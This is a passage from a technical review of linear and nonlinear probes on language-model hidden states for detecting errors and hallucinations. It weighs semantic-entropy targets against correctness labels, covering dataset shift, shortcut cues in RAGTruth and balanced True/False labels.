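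Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found a more favourable result for linear probes. They varied how well a shortcut predicted the label and how strongly it appeared in the input. Linear models showed relatively little bias towards the feature that appeared more strongly, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced a bias. Their inputs combined only two features and had no separate noise. A model can't memorise exceptions without something to tell them apart, which may explain why the result differs from Puli and colleagues'. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the label, so it is probably closer to Puli and colleagues' data.

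### Covariate shift and concept shift

Premise 3 is about whether a relationship learned on one dataset holds on another. Statisticians distinguish two ways in which data can change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define them for problems in which the inputs x determine the label y:

- In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y | x) stays the same.
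- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, but P(x) stays the same.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when x causes y. Semantic entropy fits this assumption well because, given the same question, prompt and sampling settings, a model has the same distribution of answers whichever dataset the question came from. The method for grouping answers and the cut-off between high and low entropy must also stay the same. If a developer recalculated the cut-off for each dataset, the same question could be "high" in one and "low" in another.

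Correctness differs from an internal target when a probe reduces the question to a few features. For the full question, the right answer is the same in every dataset unless the facts change, so a given model's chance of answering correctly is also fixed.

In the topic example, suppose some chemistry questions are easy, and the model gets them right 80% of the time, while the rest are hard, and it gets them right 20% of the time. If the share of easy questions rises from a third to five-sixths, the model's accuracy on chemistry rises from 40% to 70%. The model's chance of getting any given question right stays the same, so this is covariate shift with respect to the full input. But for a probe whose only input is the topic, the relationship between "chemistry" and "right" has changed.

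*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves a general result about such cases. Suppose P(y | x) is the same in two datasets, and a classifier sees only a reduced version of x. The relationship between the reduced input and the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the reduced input is sufficient, meaning it predicts the label as well as the full input does. The guarantee covers every new dataset whose inputs could also have occurred in the training data.

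This makes premise 3 precise. S is sufficient for an entropy label because, once S is known, nothing else about the question helps predict whether S is above the cut-off. A probe that estimates S accurately therefore keeps a stable relationship with its label. S is not sufficient for correctness where confident errors vary by topic, and nobody has identified a small set of features that is. But if an entropy probe estimates S poorly, its relationship with its label is not guaranteed to be stable either, so premise 3 also depends on premise 1.

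In practice, a new dataset often changes both P(x) and the relationship between the probe's features and correctness. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put these combined shifts in a separate category, which they considered impossible to solve at the time. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no method can be robust to arbitrary concept shift, meaning changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, so a model needs new information, such as fresh labelled examples, to adapt.

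A stable relationship doesn't guarantee good predictions on completely new topics. If none of the new inputs could have occurred in the training data, the probe has to extrapolate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(y | x) is not well defined when the two sets of inputs don't overlap. An entropy probe trained on trivia may therefore mispredict the model's uncertainty about chemistry, even though the model produces its answers in the same way.

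The evidence on correctness probes broadly fits premise 3, with exceptions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reviews earlier studies, including one in which correctness probes trained on several subjects worked on another subject. In a different study, correctness probes transferred between similar reasoning datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed. Stacey and colleagues plotted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for TriviaQA along the directions that best predicted answer quality in various training sets. The less the training data resembled TriviaQA, the more the good and bad answers overlapped. These results concern only correctness, but premise 3 also requires the link to uncertainty to hold up better than the link to correctness.

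### The cost of predicting a proxy

Even if premise 3 is true, the entropy probe predicts only a proxy for error, and we can calculate how much this reduces its ability to detect errors. Let U be the binary label of high or low uncertainty, p the share of wrong answers that have high uncertainty, and q the share of right answers that do. Let A be the probe's AUROC for separating high from low uncertainty. The main assumption is that the probe's score depends on correctness only through U, so among answers with the same U, wrong ones score no higher or lower than right ones.

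Now draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random. There are three possibilities:

- The wrong answer has high uncertainty and the right one low, with probability p(1 − q). The wrong answer then gets the higher score with probability A.
- The wrong answer has low uncertainty and the right one high, with probability (1 − p)q. The wrong answer then gets the higher score with probability 1 − A.
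- Both have the same level of uncertainty. The score is then no better than a coin flip at ordering them.

Adding these up, with ties counted as half, gives

AUROC for error = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p − q)

The probe's advantage over guessing is therefore multiplied by p − q. With A = 0.9, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the AUROC for error is 0.70. If p falls to 0.5 because more of the errors are confident, the AUROC drops to 0.58, even though the probe predicts uncertainty as well as before. A probe that predicted U perfectly would score only 0.75 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

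In the topic example, when all errors come with high uncertainty, p is 1 and q is 0.13, so the formula gives an entropy probe with A = 0.9 an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting errors. When most chemistry errors are confident, p is 0.29 and q is 0.04, and the AUROC is only 0.60. An entropy probe misses the confident errors that make the topic useful to a correctness probe, so these errors support premise 2 but weaken premise 4.

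In the confident case, a probe that reads only the topic scores 0.77 on familiar data, compared with 0.60 for the entropy probe. If the two topics swap error rates while the model's uncertainty stays the same, the topic probe falls to 0.23 and the entropy probe stays at 0.60. The entropy probe is a poor detector on both datasets, but it is much safer if the developer expects this kind of change.

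The formula's algebra is known from research on noisy labels. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derive an equivalent relation between AUROC on clean and corrupted labels, and credit Menon and colleagues (2015) with first showing that the same ranking maximizes AUROC on both. Here U is the clean label and correctness is the corrupted one.

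This result implies that if the hidden state carried no information about error beyond U, and p were greater than q, the ranking that best separates wrong from right answers would also best separate high from low uncertainty. With unlimited data, probes trained on the two labels could then rank answers equally well, and the internal label's only advantage would be that it is less noisy. If the internal label still led with plenty of data, its lead would have to come from something else, such as the topic cues in premise 2. Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that the result can fail for losses that lack a certain symmetry, including the logistic loss, which is often used to train probes.

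The main assumption behind the formula can fail in two ways. First, U is binary, but entropy is continuous. If answers with an entropy of 2.3 nats are wrong more often than those with 1.2, a probe whose score also rises between the two will do better than the formula predicts. Second, the score may depend on a cue that is related to error even among equally uncertain answers. For example, an entropy probe that has learned to give chemistry answers higher scores will happen to catch some confident chemistry errors, but it will do worse than the formula predicts where chemistry is the model's stronger subject.

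A developer also can't assume that p, q and A will stay the same on new data. Premise 3 concerns A, and premise 4 concerns p and q, which describe the link between uncertainty and error. The values of p and q depend on both what the model has learned wrongly and what it has failed to learn, and the mix differs between sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for entropy itself, which would correspond to a p − q of only about 0.16 if entropy were a binary label.

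Training on an internal label therefore still leaves a risk of concept shift, but moves much of it from thousands of probe weights to two rates, p and q, which a developer can estimate from a small graded sample. If the sample has 50 wrong and 50 right answers, and the true rates are p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the standard error of p − q is about 0.09. For a probe with A = 0.9, this makes the AUROC for error uncertain by about 0.03. The sample has to come from the new data, so the developer still needs some external labels to check premise 4.

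## Whether the activations contain the model's own uncertainty

The 2024 experiment showed that probes can predict semantic entropy fairly well, but this alone doesn't establish premise 1. Some questions, such as one about an obscure medieval bishop, would probably make almost any model uncertain, and a probe could learn to recognise them without reading anything specific to the model. The argument for internal targets requires a probe to read the uncertainty itself, so the hidden states must contain information about this particular model that can't be inferred from the question alone.

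### What a model's own hidden states add

One way to look for such information is to compare a probe on a model's own hidden states with a probe on another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) graded one model's answers and trained probes to predict the grades from the question, before the model had written anything. Some probes read the hidden states of the model that gave the answers, and others read those of a different model given the same question.

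They divide a hidden state into a public and a private part. The public part is whatever any capable model could extract from the question, such as its topic and the people it mentions. The private part is specific to the model, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant fact. Another model's hidden states contain the public part but not the first model's private part, so any advantage the first model's own hidden states have in predicting its correctness should come from the private part. This is an indirect test of premise 1, because the label is correctness rather than uncertainty. But if the private part contains the model's uncertainty, and uncertainty is related to error, the private part should help predict errors.

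The experiment used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotPotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). The probes read the last token of the question at every fifth layer, and the main results average the AUROC over those layers.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no general advantage in predicting when it would be right. In a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's hidden states beat the best alternative by about 2 points on the factual datasets, but those of Llama and Qwen-2.5 did about the same as another model's or slightly worse. Gemma's hidden states were also good at predicting when the other models would be right, so its advantage may come from representing questions better in general.

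The models were right and wrong on the same questions too often for this test to reveal a private signal, so one could still exist. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Llama was right would also correctly predict whether Gemma was right on about 80% of the factual questions, without any information about Gemma.

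To remove this substitute, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. They trained the probes on all the questions. If they had trained on the disagreements alone, the two models' labels would have been opposites, and a probe could have predicted one model's success by detecting the other's failure.

On these questions, a model's own hidden states did better than another model's for all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In mathematics, the other model's hidden states did about as well or better. The MATH result is stronger evidence than the GSM1K result, because each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 MATH questions but only 142 to 216 GSM1K questions.

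The factual advantage is about 5% of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. In the version with Qwen-3-32B, the difference for the three original models was 1.5 to 3.4 AUROC points averaged over layers, and 3.0 to 8.1 points at the best layer. From the differences and percentages, we can calculate that the models' own hidden states scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, averaged over layers, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual test sets.

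Most of what these correctness probes detect before an answer is therefore public. The small private advantage may come partly from the other model's probe doing badly. If that probe has learned to detect when its own model is right, it will be wrong about the first model whenever the two models disagree. This would still be evidence of a private signal, but in the other model's hidden states.

The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and then grew. We would expect this pattern if the private part reflects how well the model retrieves a fact, because retrieval happens over many layers. In mathematics, the advantage was not consistent at any layer.

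### Features for known and unknown entities

If the advantage comes from retrieval, the names in a question should matter a lot. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by replacing each question with "This text discusses" and a list of its named entities and nouns. Probes on the target model's hidden states for these lists kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets, but fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of word problems.

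Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the features that might be responsible. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, often with meanings a person can recognise. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

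One feature was active mainly on known entities, such as Michael Jordan, and another mainly on unknown ones, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan". Both patterns held across all four types of entity. When the researchers greatly strengthened the second feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every question. They also found a feature in another Gemma chat model whose activation before the answer separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

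These results suggest that the model uses the features to decide whether it can answer. Che and Li (2026) tested that interpretation in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* The features still separated known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised the rate of declined questions from 33% to 79%. However, that edit pushed the feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. When Che and Li set it to a high but natural value, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. The method could detect effects of natural values, since a similar edit to a direction associated with refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points.

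In a second test, Che and Li asked the same question using either an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") or a rare alias ("BFP4F"). Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state at the last token of the common name into the question with the alias recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the value of the known-entity feature recovered none. This suggests that the information the model needed to answer better was in the hidden state but not in this feature.

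A monitor only has to predict errors, so it can rely on a feature that the model doesn't use. But a feature that merely accompanies the model's uncertainty might stop tracking it on new data, even if the model retrieves facts in the same way. Neither good predictions on familiar questions nor a strong effect from artificially editing the feature rules this out.

### Confidence before and after an answer

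A model's uncertainty about a question differs from its confidence in the answer it has just written. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the second in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer. They asked whether the model computes the rating only on request or already has the relevant information when it finishes answering.

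The results support the second explanation. In one experiment, the researchers took the hidden state at the line break after a low-confidence answer and put it in the same place after a high-confidence answer to another question. The model's confidence rating fell, although the second question and its answer had not changed. Swapping hidden states between two high-confidence answers had a much smaller effect, so the disruption alone did not cause the fall. Preventing the token that produces the rating from attending directly to the question and answer made little difference. The model appears to collect information about its confidence at the line break and retrieve it later.

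By contrast, editing the hidden state at the token just before the answer had no effect on the rating. A linear probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% after the answer. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes did almost as well at the end of the question as at the end of the answer. Both findings can be true because a model's hidden states can reflect its range of possible answers before it writes one, whereas rating one particular answer is easier once that answer exists.

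Six measures of the token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the confidence ratings, so the stored confidence is not simply a copy of those probabilities. The ratings were worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) points to the same limitation.

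### Separating uncertainty from error

A probe might detect errors by reading uncertainty, or it might read something related to error that is present even when the model is confident. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the two with sparse autoencoders. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

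Patel and colleagues divided these questions again by whether the answer was right, which gave four groups. They looked for uncertainty features by comparing uncertain and confident answers that were all correct, and for incorrectness features by comparing wrong and right answers that were all confident. They called a feature "confounded" if it passed both tests. They then suppressed features by setting them to zero while the model answered.

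| Type of feature | Number found in Llama | Effect of suppression in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | The worst single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Accuracy changed by −0.03 points per feature on average |
| Confounded | 102 | Suppressing 55 selected features raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut entropy by 75% |

The large effect of the uncertainty features is good evidence that the model uses them, but less informative about premise 1. The biggest losses came from the last layers, where the hidden state is about to become the probabilities of the four options, and the study defined uncertainty by those same probabilities. The harder task for an entropy probe is to detect uncertainty about words the model will write later, which a multiple-choice question with a one-token answer doesn't test.

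Patel and colleagues describe the confounded features as harmful to the model's output, which is true only of the 55 they selected because suppressing each one lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. Without the accuracy condition, they selected 86 features, and suppressing those reduced accuracy by 10.8 points. Suppressing the 55 could still be bad for a monitor that relies on output entropy, because it made the model much more confident but only slightly more accurate.

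Without any suppression, just three of the confounded features, all from layer 18, predicted whether Llama's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.79. When Llama answered only if the predicted chance of being right was at least 60%, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but it answered only 53% of the questions. With a lower threshold, it answered 90% of the questions with 66% accuracy. When Llama could instead choose an "I don't know" option, it answered 91% of the questions with 64% accuracy.

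However, the entropy of the four options scored 0.81 without a probe. The three features therefore provide roughly the same information as this entropy, in compact form and slightly earlier. The abstention result doesn't show that they detect errors that output uncertainty misses.

Patel and colleagues identified features associated only with incorrectness by comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones. These features predicted errors little better than chance. If this result is general, a probe would have trouble detecting confident errors whatever label it was trained on. But this group of features was poorly defined. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their classification, compared with 90% of its confounded features. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of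 tests, so some may be false positives. A probe on the full hidden state could also combine many weak signals that a small set of features leaves out.

### Human difficulty and the model's own difficulty

The strongest evidence against Kossen and colleagues' suggestion that a property of the model is easier to decode comes from mathematics. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of 60 models to predict problem difficulty. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe orders the problems correctly and 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one. The best score was 0.88 when the difficulty ratings came from people's results in the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and 0.58 when they came from language models' results.

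This comparison has limited relevance to internal targets because the model-based ratings came from other models' results on a public leaderboard, so they didn't measure difficulty for the model under study. They also covered different problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, which may vary less in difficulty than competition problems and so be harder to rank.

Lugoloobi and colleagues later made a fairer comparison, using the same AMC problems for both human difficulty and each model's own success rate. They also trained a baseline on the words in the problem, without hidden states. The table gives the rank correlations.

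| Model | Human difficulty, hidden states | Human difficulty, words | Own success rate, hidden states | Own success rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

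The original finding that human difficulty is easier to decode than the model's own success rate therefore holds even on identical problems. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a linear probe could sort olympiad-style problems by their annotated difficulty.

Noise in the labels explains only part of the gap. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect probe would correlate at about 0.85 with rates estimated from 5 answers, and at 0.98 with rates estimated from 50. Noise therefore probably lowered the GPT-OSS scores, which used rates from 5 answers, but it can't explain a Qwen score of 0.64, since those rates came from 50.

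The word baseline suggests a better explanation for the high scores on human difficulty. Much of that difficulty can be predicted from a problem's words, perhaps because certain topics appear mainly in hard questions. Hidden states improved on the word baseline by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success rate. These gains are not strictly comparable, since improvement is harder near the top of the scale, but they suggest that hidden states add at least as much when predicting the model's success as when predicting human difficulty, even though the final score is lower.

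Human difficulty ratings were easier to predict from the activations, but they were less useful for predicting failures. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted which problems the model would get wrong better than the human ratings themselves did, at every reasoning level. The model's answer to each problem was the majority vote over five attempts. At higher reasoning levels, the model wrote more on problems that people find hard, including ones it could solve reliably.

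More reasoning also made success harder to predict in advance. A linear probe's AUROC, averaged over three other mathematics benchmarks, fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning. A small nonlinear probe scored 0.76 at high reasoning, which suggests that the activations still contained some of the information in a form that a linear probe could not extract. But the nonlinear probe did much worse than the linear one at predicting AMC success rates. A likely reason for the general decline is that the probe reads the hidden state before the model starts reasoning, and more of the computation that determines the answer happens after that point when the model reasons more.

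A success rate depends on both the model's behaviour and an answer key, and none of these studies compared semantic entropy with human difficulty on the same questions. Even so, the results show that a label based on the model's own behaviour can be harder to decode than other people's test results. How easily a probe can read a label seems to depend more on how much the question reveals about it and how much of the relevant computation the model has finished by the token that the probe reads. Semantic entropy for short factual answers does fairly well on both counts, so the premise is plausible there. It is much less certain for a model that will reason through thousands of tokens before answering.

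## Shortcuts that correctness labels teach

A hidden state that contains the model's uncertainty also contains the topic of the question, the length of the answer and the format of the prompt. A correctness probe's score doesn't show which of these the probe uses. Premise 2 is that a probe trained on correctness labels relies more on cues such as topic, length and format than one trained on internal labels. Researchers have mostly tested whether correctness probes learn shortcuts, and have rarely compared the two kinds of label.

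### Control tasks

The same problem arose when researchers used probes to study grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could score well because the hidden states encode parts of speech, or only because it had memorised a tag for each word. To measure memorisation, they built a control task that assigned each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's hidden states can't encode these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising.

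They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one could have reached its score while relying much less on ELMo's representations.

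*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. This makes the control unusually easy to memorise and a poor model of real language.

A control task also measures how much a probe can memorise, not which cue it uses. A monitor's developer needs to know the cue, and a newer version of the control comes closer to showing it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate hidden states that led to success from those that led to failure. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels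 shuffled among the states at each position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were not relying on position alone.

A developer could test a correctness probe for a topic shortcut in the same way, by shuffling the grades within each topic. This works only for cues the developer has thought of.

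### Task format in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) identifies a cue that several leading detectors may have relied on. The paper studies RAGTruth, a set of 17,790 model responses in which human annotators marked hallucinations, meaning claims that the source material in the prompt does not support. The responses answer questions from short extracts, summarise news, or describe a business from structured data.

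With Llama-2-7B, hallucinations appeared in 86% of the business descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. The business prompts are also easy to recognise because they contain JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks. A linear probe on the model's last layer identified them with an AUROC of 1.0.

The researchers then wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored an AUROC of 0.712 on the Llama-2-7B test set because hallucination rates there were about 82% for business descriptions and 34% to 35% for the other two tasks. With equal numbers of each task, business descriptions make up 54% of the responses with hallucinations and 12% of the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

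The table compares this rule with published results for three detectors. SAPLMA is a correctness probe. ReDeEP compares how much the model draws on the source with how much it draws on its own stored knowledge, and its settings need tuning on each dataset.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.712 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
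| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| ReDeEP, token version | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 |

The semantic entropy probe did no better than the correctness probe here, and neither clearly beat a rule that doesn't use the response. This casts some doubt on premise 2. If models are also less certain when they write business descriptions, an entropy probe can learn the format cue as easily as a correctness probe. The entropy probe might instead have detected real uncertainty that differs by task, but only separate scores for each task could show this, and the comparison doesn't include them for this probe.

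Dubanowska and colleagues controlled for the format cue by scoring each task separately. ReDeEP's AUROC with Llama-2-7B fell from 0.73 on the whole dataset to 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. Their own linear probes fell from 0.80 overall to 0.69, 0.64 and 0.66 on the same tasks. Some signal therefore remained within each task, but the format cue had made it look much stronger.

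Little of this signal carried over to new data. Detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD had overall scores of 0.48 to 0.55 for Llama-2-7B. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave similar results. Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was also poor, although SAPLMA reached 0.65 in one direction.

The linear probes may have transferred somewhat better than these numbers suggest. Their reported AUROCs almost always equal the average of their recall on the two classes, which happens when AUROC is computed from yes/no predictions instead of scores. Computed this way, AUROC is 0.5 for a probe that ranks new answers well but puts them all on one side of its threshold. SAPLMA's numbers don't show this pattern, but it still scored only 0.55 on SQuAD. The transfer tests confirm that correctness probes fail, but they did not include the semantic entropy probe, so they don't show that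 an internal target would have done better.

### Clues in the question and in the answer text

Seo and colleagues wanted to measure all the cues in a question at once, including those that, unlike prompt format, nobody has pointed out. They gave each question to a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which stores very few facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets with no input from Llama. Part of this score reflects how hard the questions are for all models, which isn't a shortcut.

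On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the encoder scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89. When the researchers split the data so that the training and test questions came from different domains, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. The probe lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, but its lead over the encoder roughly doubled. This shows that the hidden states contained a signal specific to the model, which easier cues tied to the question's domain had obscured in the original split.

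One of the cues they describe can arise only from an external label. Many answer keys list a single answer where several are right. If the key gives Daniel Bernoulli's field as physics, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Such gaps are more common for some types of question than others, so a probe can learn to recognize the types where the key is often incomplete and appear to detect the model's errors.

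Seo and colleagues also tested an internal measure of confidence, the probability of the model's first token when they asked it to answer in one word. On ParaRel, this measure scored 0.69 with the original split and 0.73 with separate domains, where it beat the probe. On the other three datasets, its score changed by no more than 0.04 when they removed shortcuts. This fits the argument for internal targets, but the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Without the one-word instruction, the measure's score on ParaRel fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

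The text of the answer can also reveal the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined four datasets that supply both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on word similarity between the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. Their own correctness probe scored 0.96, but it scored 0.62 when they reran it on responses the model had written itself.

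Correctness probes outperformed a probe for the internal label, semantic entropy, on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as free of this artefact. For Llama-3.3-70B, two correctness probes scored 0.91 and the semantic entropy probe scored 0.67. The dataset may not be entirely clean, since the paper's results table gives the word-similarity baseline 0.77 there, while one of its figures puts it at about 0.50. The probe scores are also for familiar data. One of the correctness probes, trained on HaluBench, scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets.

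### A label that the answer alone cannot predict

The studies so far detect shortcuts after training. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the label so that many shortcuts would stop working during training. They appended the word "True" or "False" to a question and the model's answer, then trained a probe on the hidden state at the appended word to predict whether that word correctly labeled the answer.

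This gives four classes. Suppose a model writes 50 correct answers, 40 of them short, and 50 wrong answers, 20 of them short. A probe that detects only length would match the ordinary label 70% of the time. The table shows the results when each answer appears once with each word.

| Answer | Appended word | Label | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 (agrees) | 40 | 10 |
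| Correct | False | 0 (disagrees) | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong | True | 0 (disagrees) | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong | False | 1 (agrees) | 20 | 30 |

There are now 120 examples with short answers, 60 with each label, so length alone predicts nothing. The same holds for any feature x of the question or the answer, including the topic. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct, and z be 1 if the word agrees with its correctness. Since half the examples with feature x carry each word,

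P(z = 1 | x) = ½ P(c = 1 | x) + ½ P(c = 0 | x) = ½

The appended word alone predicts nothing either, if the training set has as many correct answers as wrong ones. Bhandari and colleagues dropped examples until the four classes were the same size.

They trained probes on TriviaQA with three small models, sampling 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions and grading the distinct ones by approximate string matching. The main probes were neural networks with three hidden layers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to predict ordinary correctness from the last token of the answer. They tested both, without retraining, on HaluEval questions (leaving out the supplied passages) and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The last column shows results for a linear probe with the balanced label.

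| Model | Test questions | Balanced label | Ordinary label | Balanced label, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.711 |
| | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.703 |
| | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.687 | 0.752 | 0.610 |
| | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 | 0.661 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.732 | 0.615 | 0.632 |
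| | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 | 0.643 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 | 0.595 |

With Gemma and Llama, the ordinary label did better than the balanced label on familiar questions but worse on both new datasets. We would expect this reversal if ordinary labels taught the probe cues that work only on TriviaQA. The balanced label did better in five of the six transfers, but only the four with Gemma and Llama show the reversal. Qwen's results fit the explanation less well because the balanced label already led by 0.12 on familiar questions, more than its 0.07 lead on HaluEval. Qwen's ordinary probe therefore seems to have been poor for some other reason.

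The study still used an answer key to decide whether each word agreed with the answer's correctness, so the balanced label is external. Its success supports the view that probes transfer better when training rewards fewer shortcuts, but not the further claim that the label should be internal. Bhandari and colleagues did not train semantic entropy probes, so the balanced label might transfer better or worse than an internal target. A developer who accepts premise 2 now has a second remedy, which is to keep the correctness grades and change how they enter the training data. This adds little computation at the time of use, since the system only has to append one word and read one more hidden state.

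#### How a probe could bring the shortcut back

A nonlinear probe can undo the balancing. In the example, short answers with "True" have the label 1 in 40 of 60 cases, and long answers with "False" have it in 30 of 40. A probe that combines length with the appended word is right 70% of the time, exactly as it was under the ordinary label. In general,

P(z = 1 | x, word = "True") = P(c = 1 | x)

so any feature that predicts correctness becomes useful again once the probe also knows which word it is looking at. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing this.

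A linear probe can only add the cues together, and each cue has the same average value for both labels, so fitting gives it no weight. For a linear probe to succeed, the model's hidden state must already encode whether the word fits the answer. The last column of the table is therefore better evidence that the balanced label removes shortcuts. The linear probe in that column beat the ordinary-label probe in five of the six transfers, though by only 0.01 to 0.05, and it lost by 0.06 on HaluEval with Llama. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary-label probe was nonlinear, and a linear probe might have transferred better with either label.

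#### Differences other than the label

The two probes also read different tokens, which could explain the result without shortcuts. Appending "True" to an answer may prompt the model to check whether the answer is true, and it gives the model one more token on which to do so. The balanced probe might then be reading the model's own verdict, which would be absent or harder to find at the end of the answer. A test on TriviaQA partly supports this. When the researchers applied the balanced probe to the last token of the answer, it still scored 0.70 with Gemma but did not significantly beat chance with Llama or Qwen. They suggest training an ordinary correctness probe at the appended word to separate the effect of the label from that of the position.

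The balanced and ordinary probes were also tested on partly different examples. For Gemma on HaluEval, the balanced probe's test set had 1,712 examples (two for each answer) and the ordinary probe's had 2,572 (one for each). This could affect the smaller differences, such as Llama's 0.02 on HaluEval. All three models are also small, and the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that linear probes can read truth more easily in larger models.

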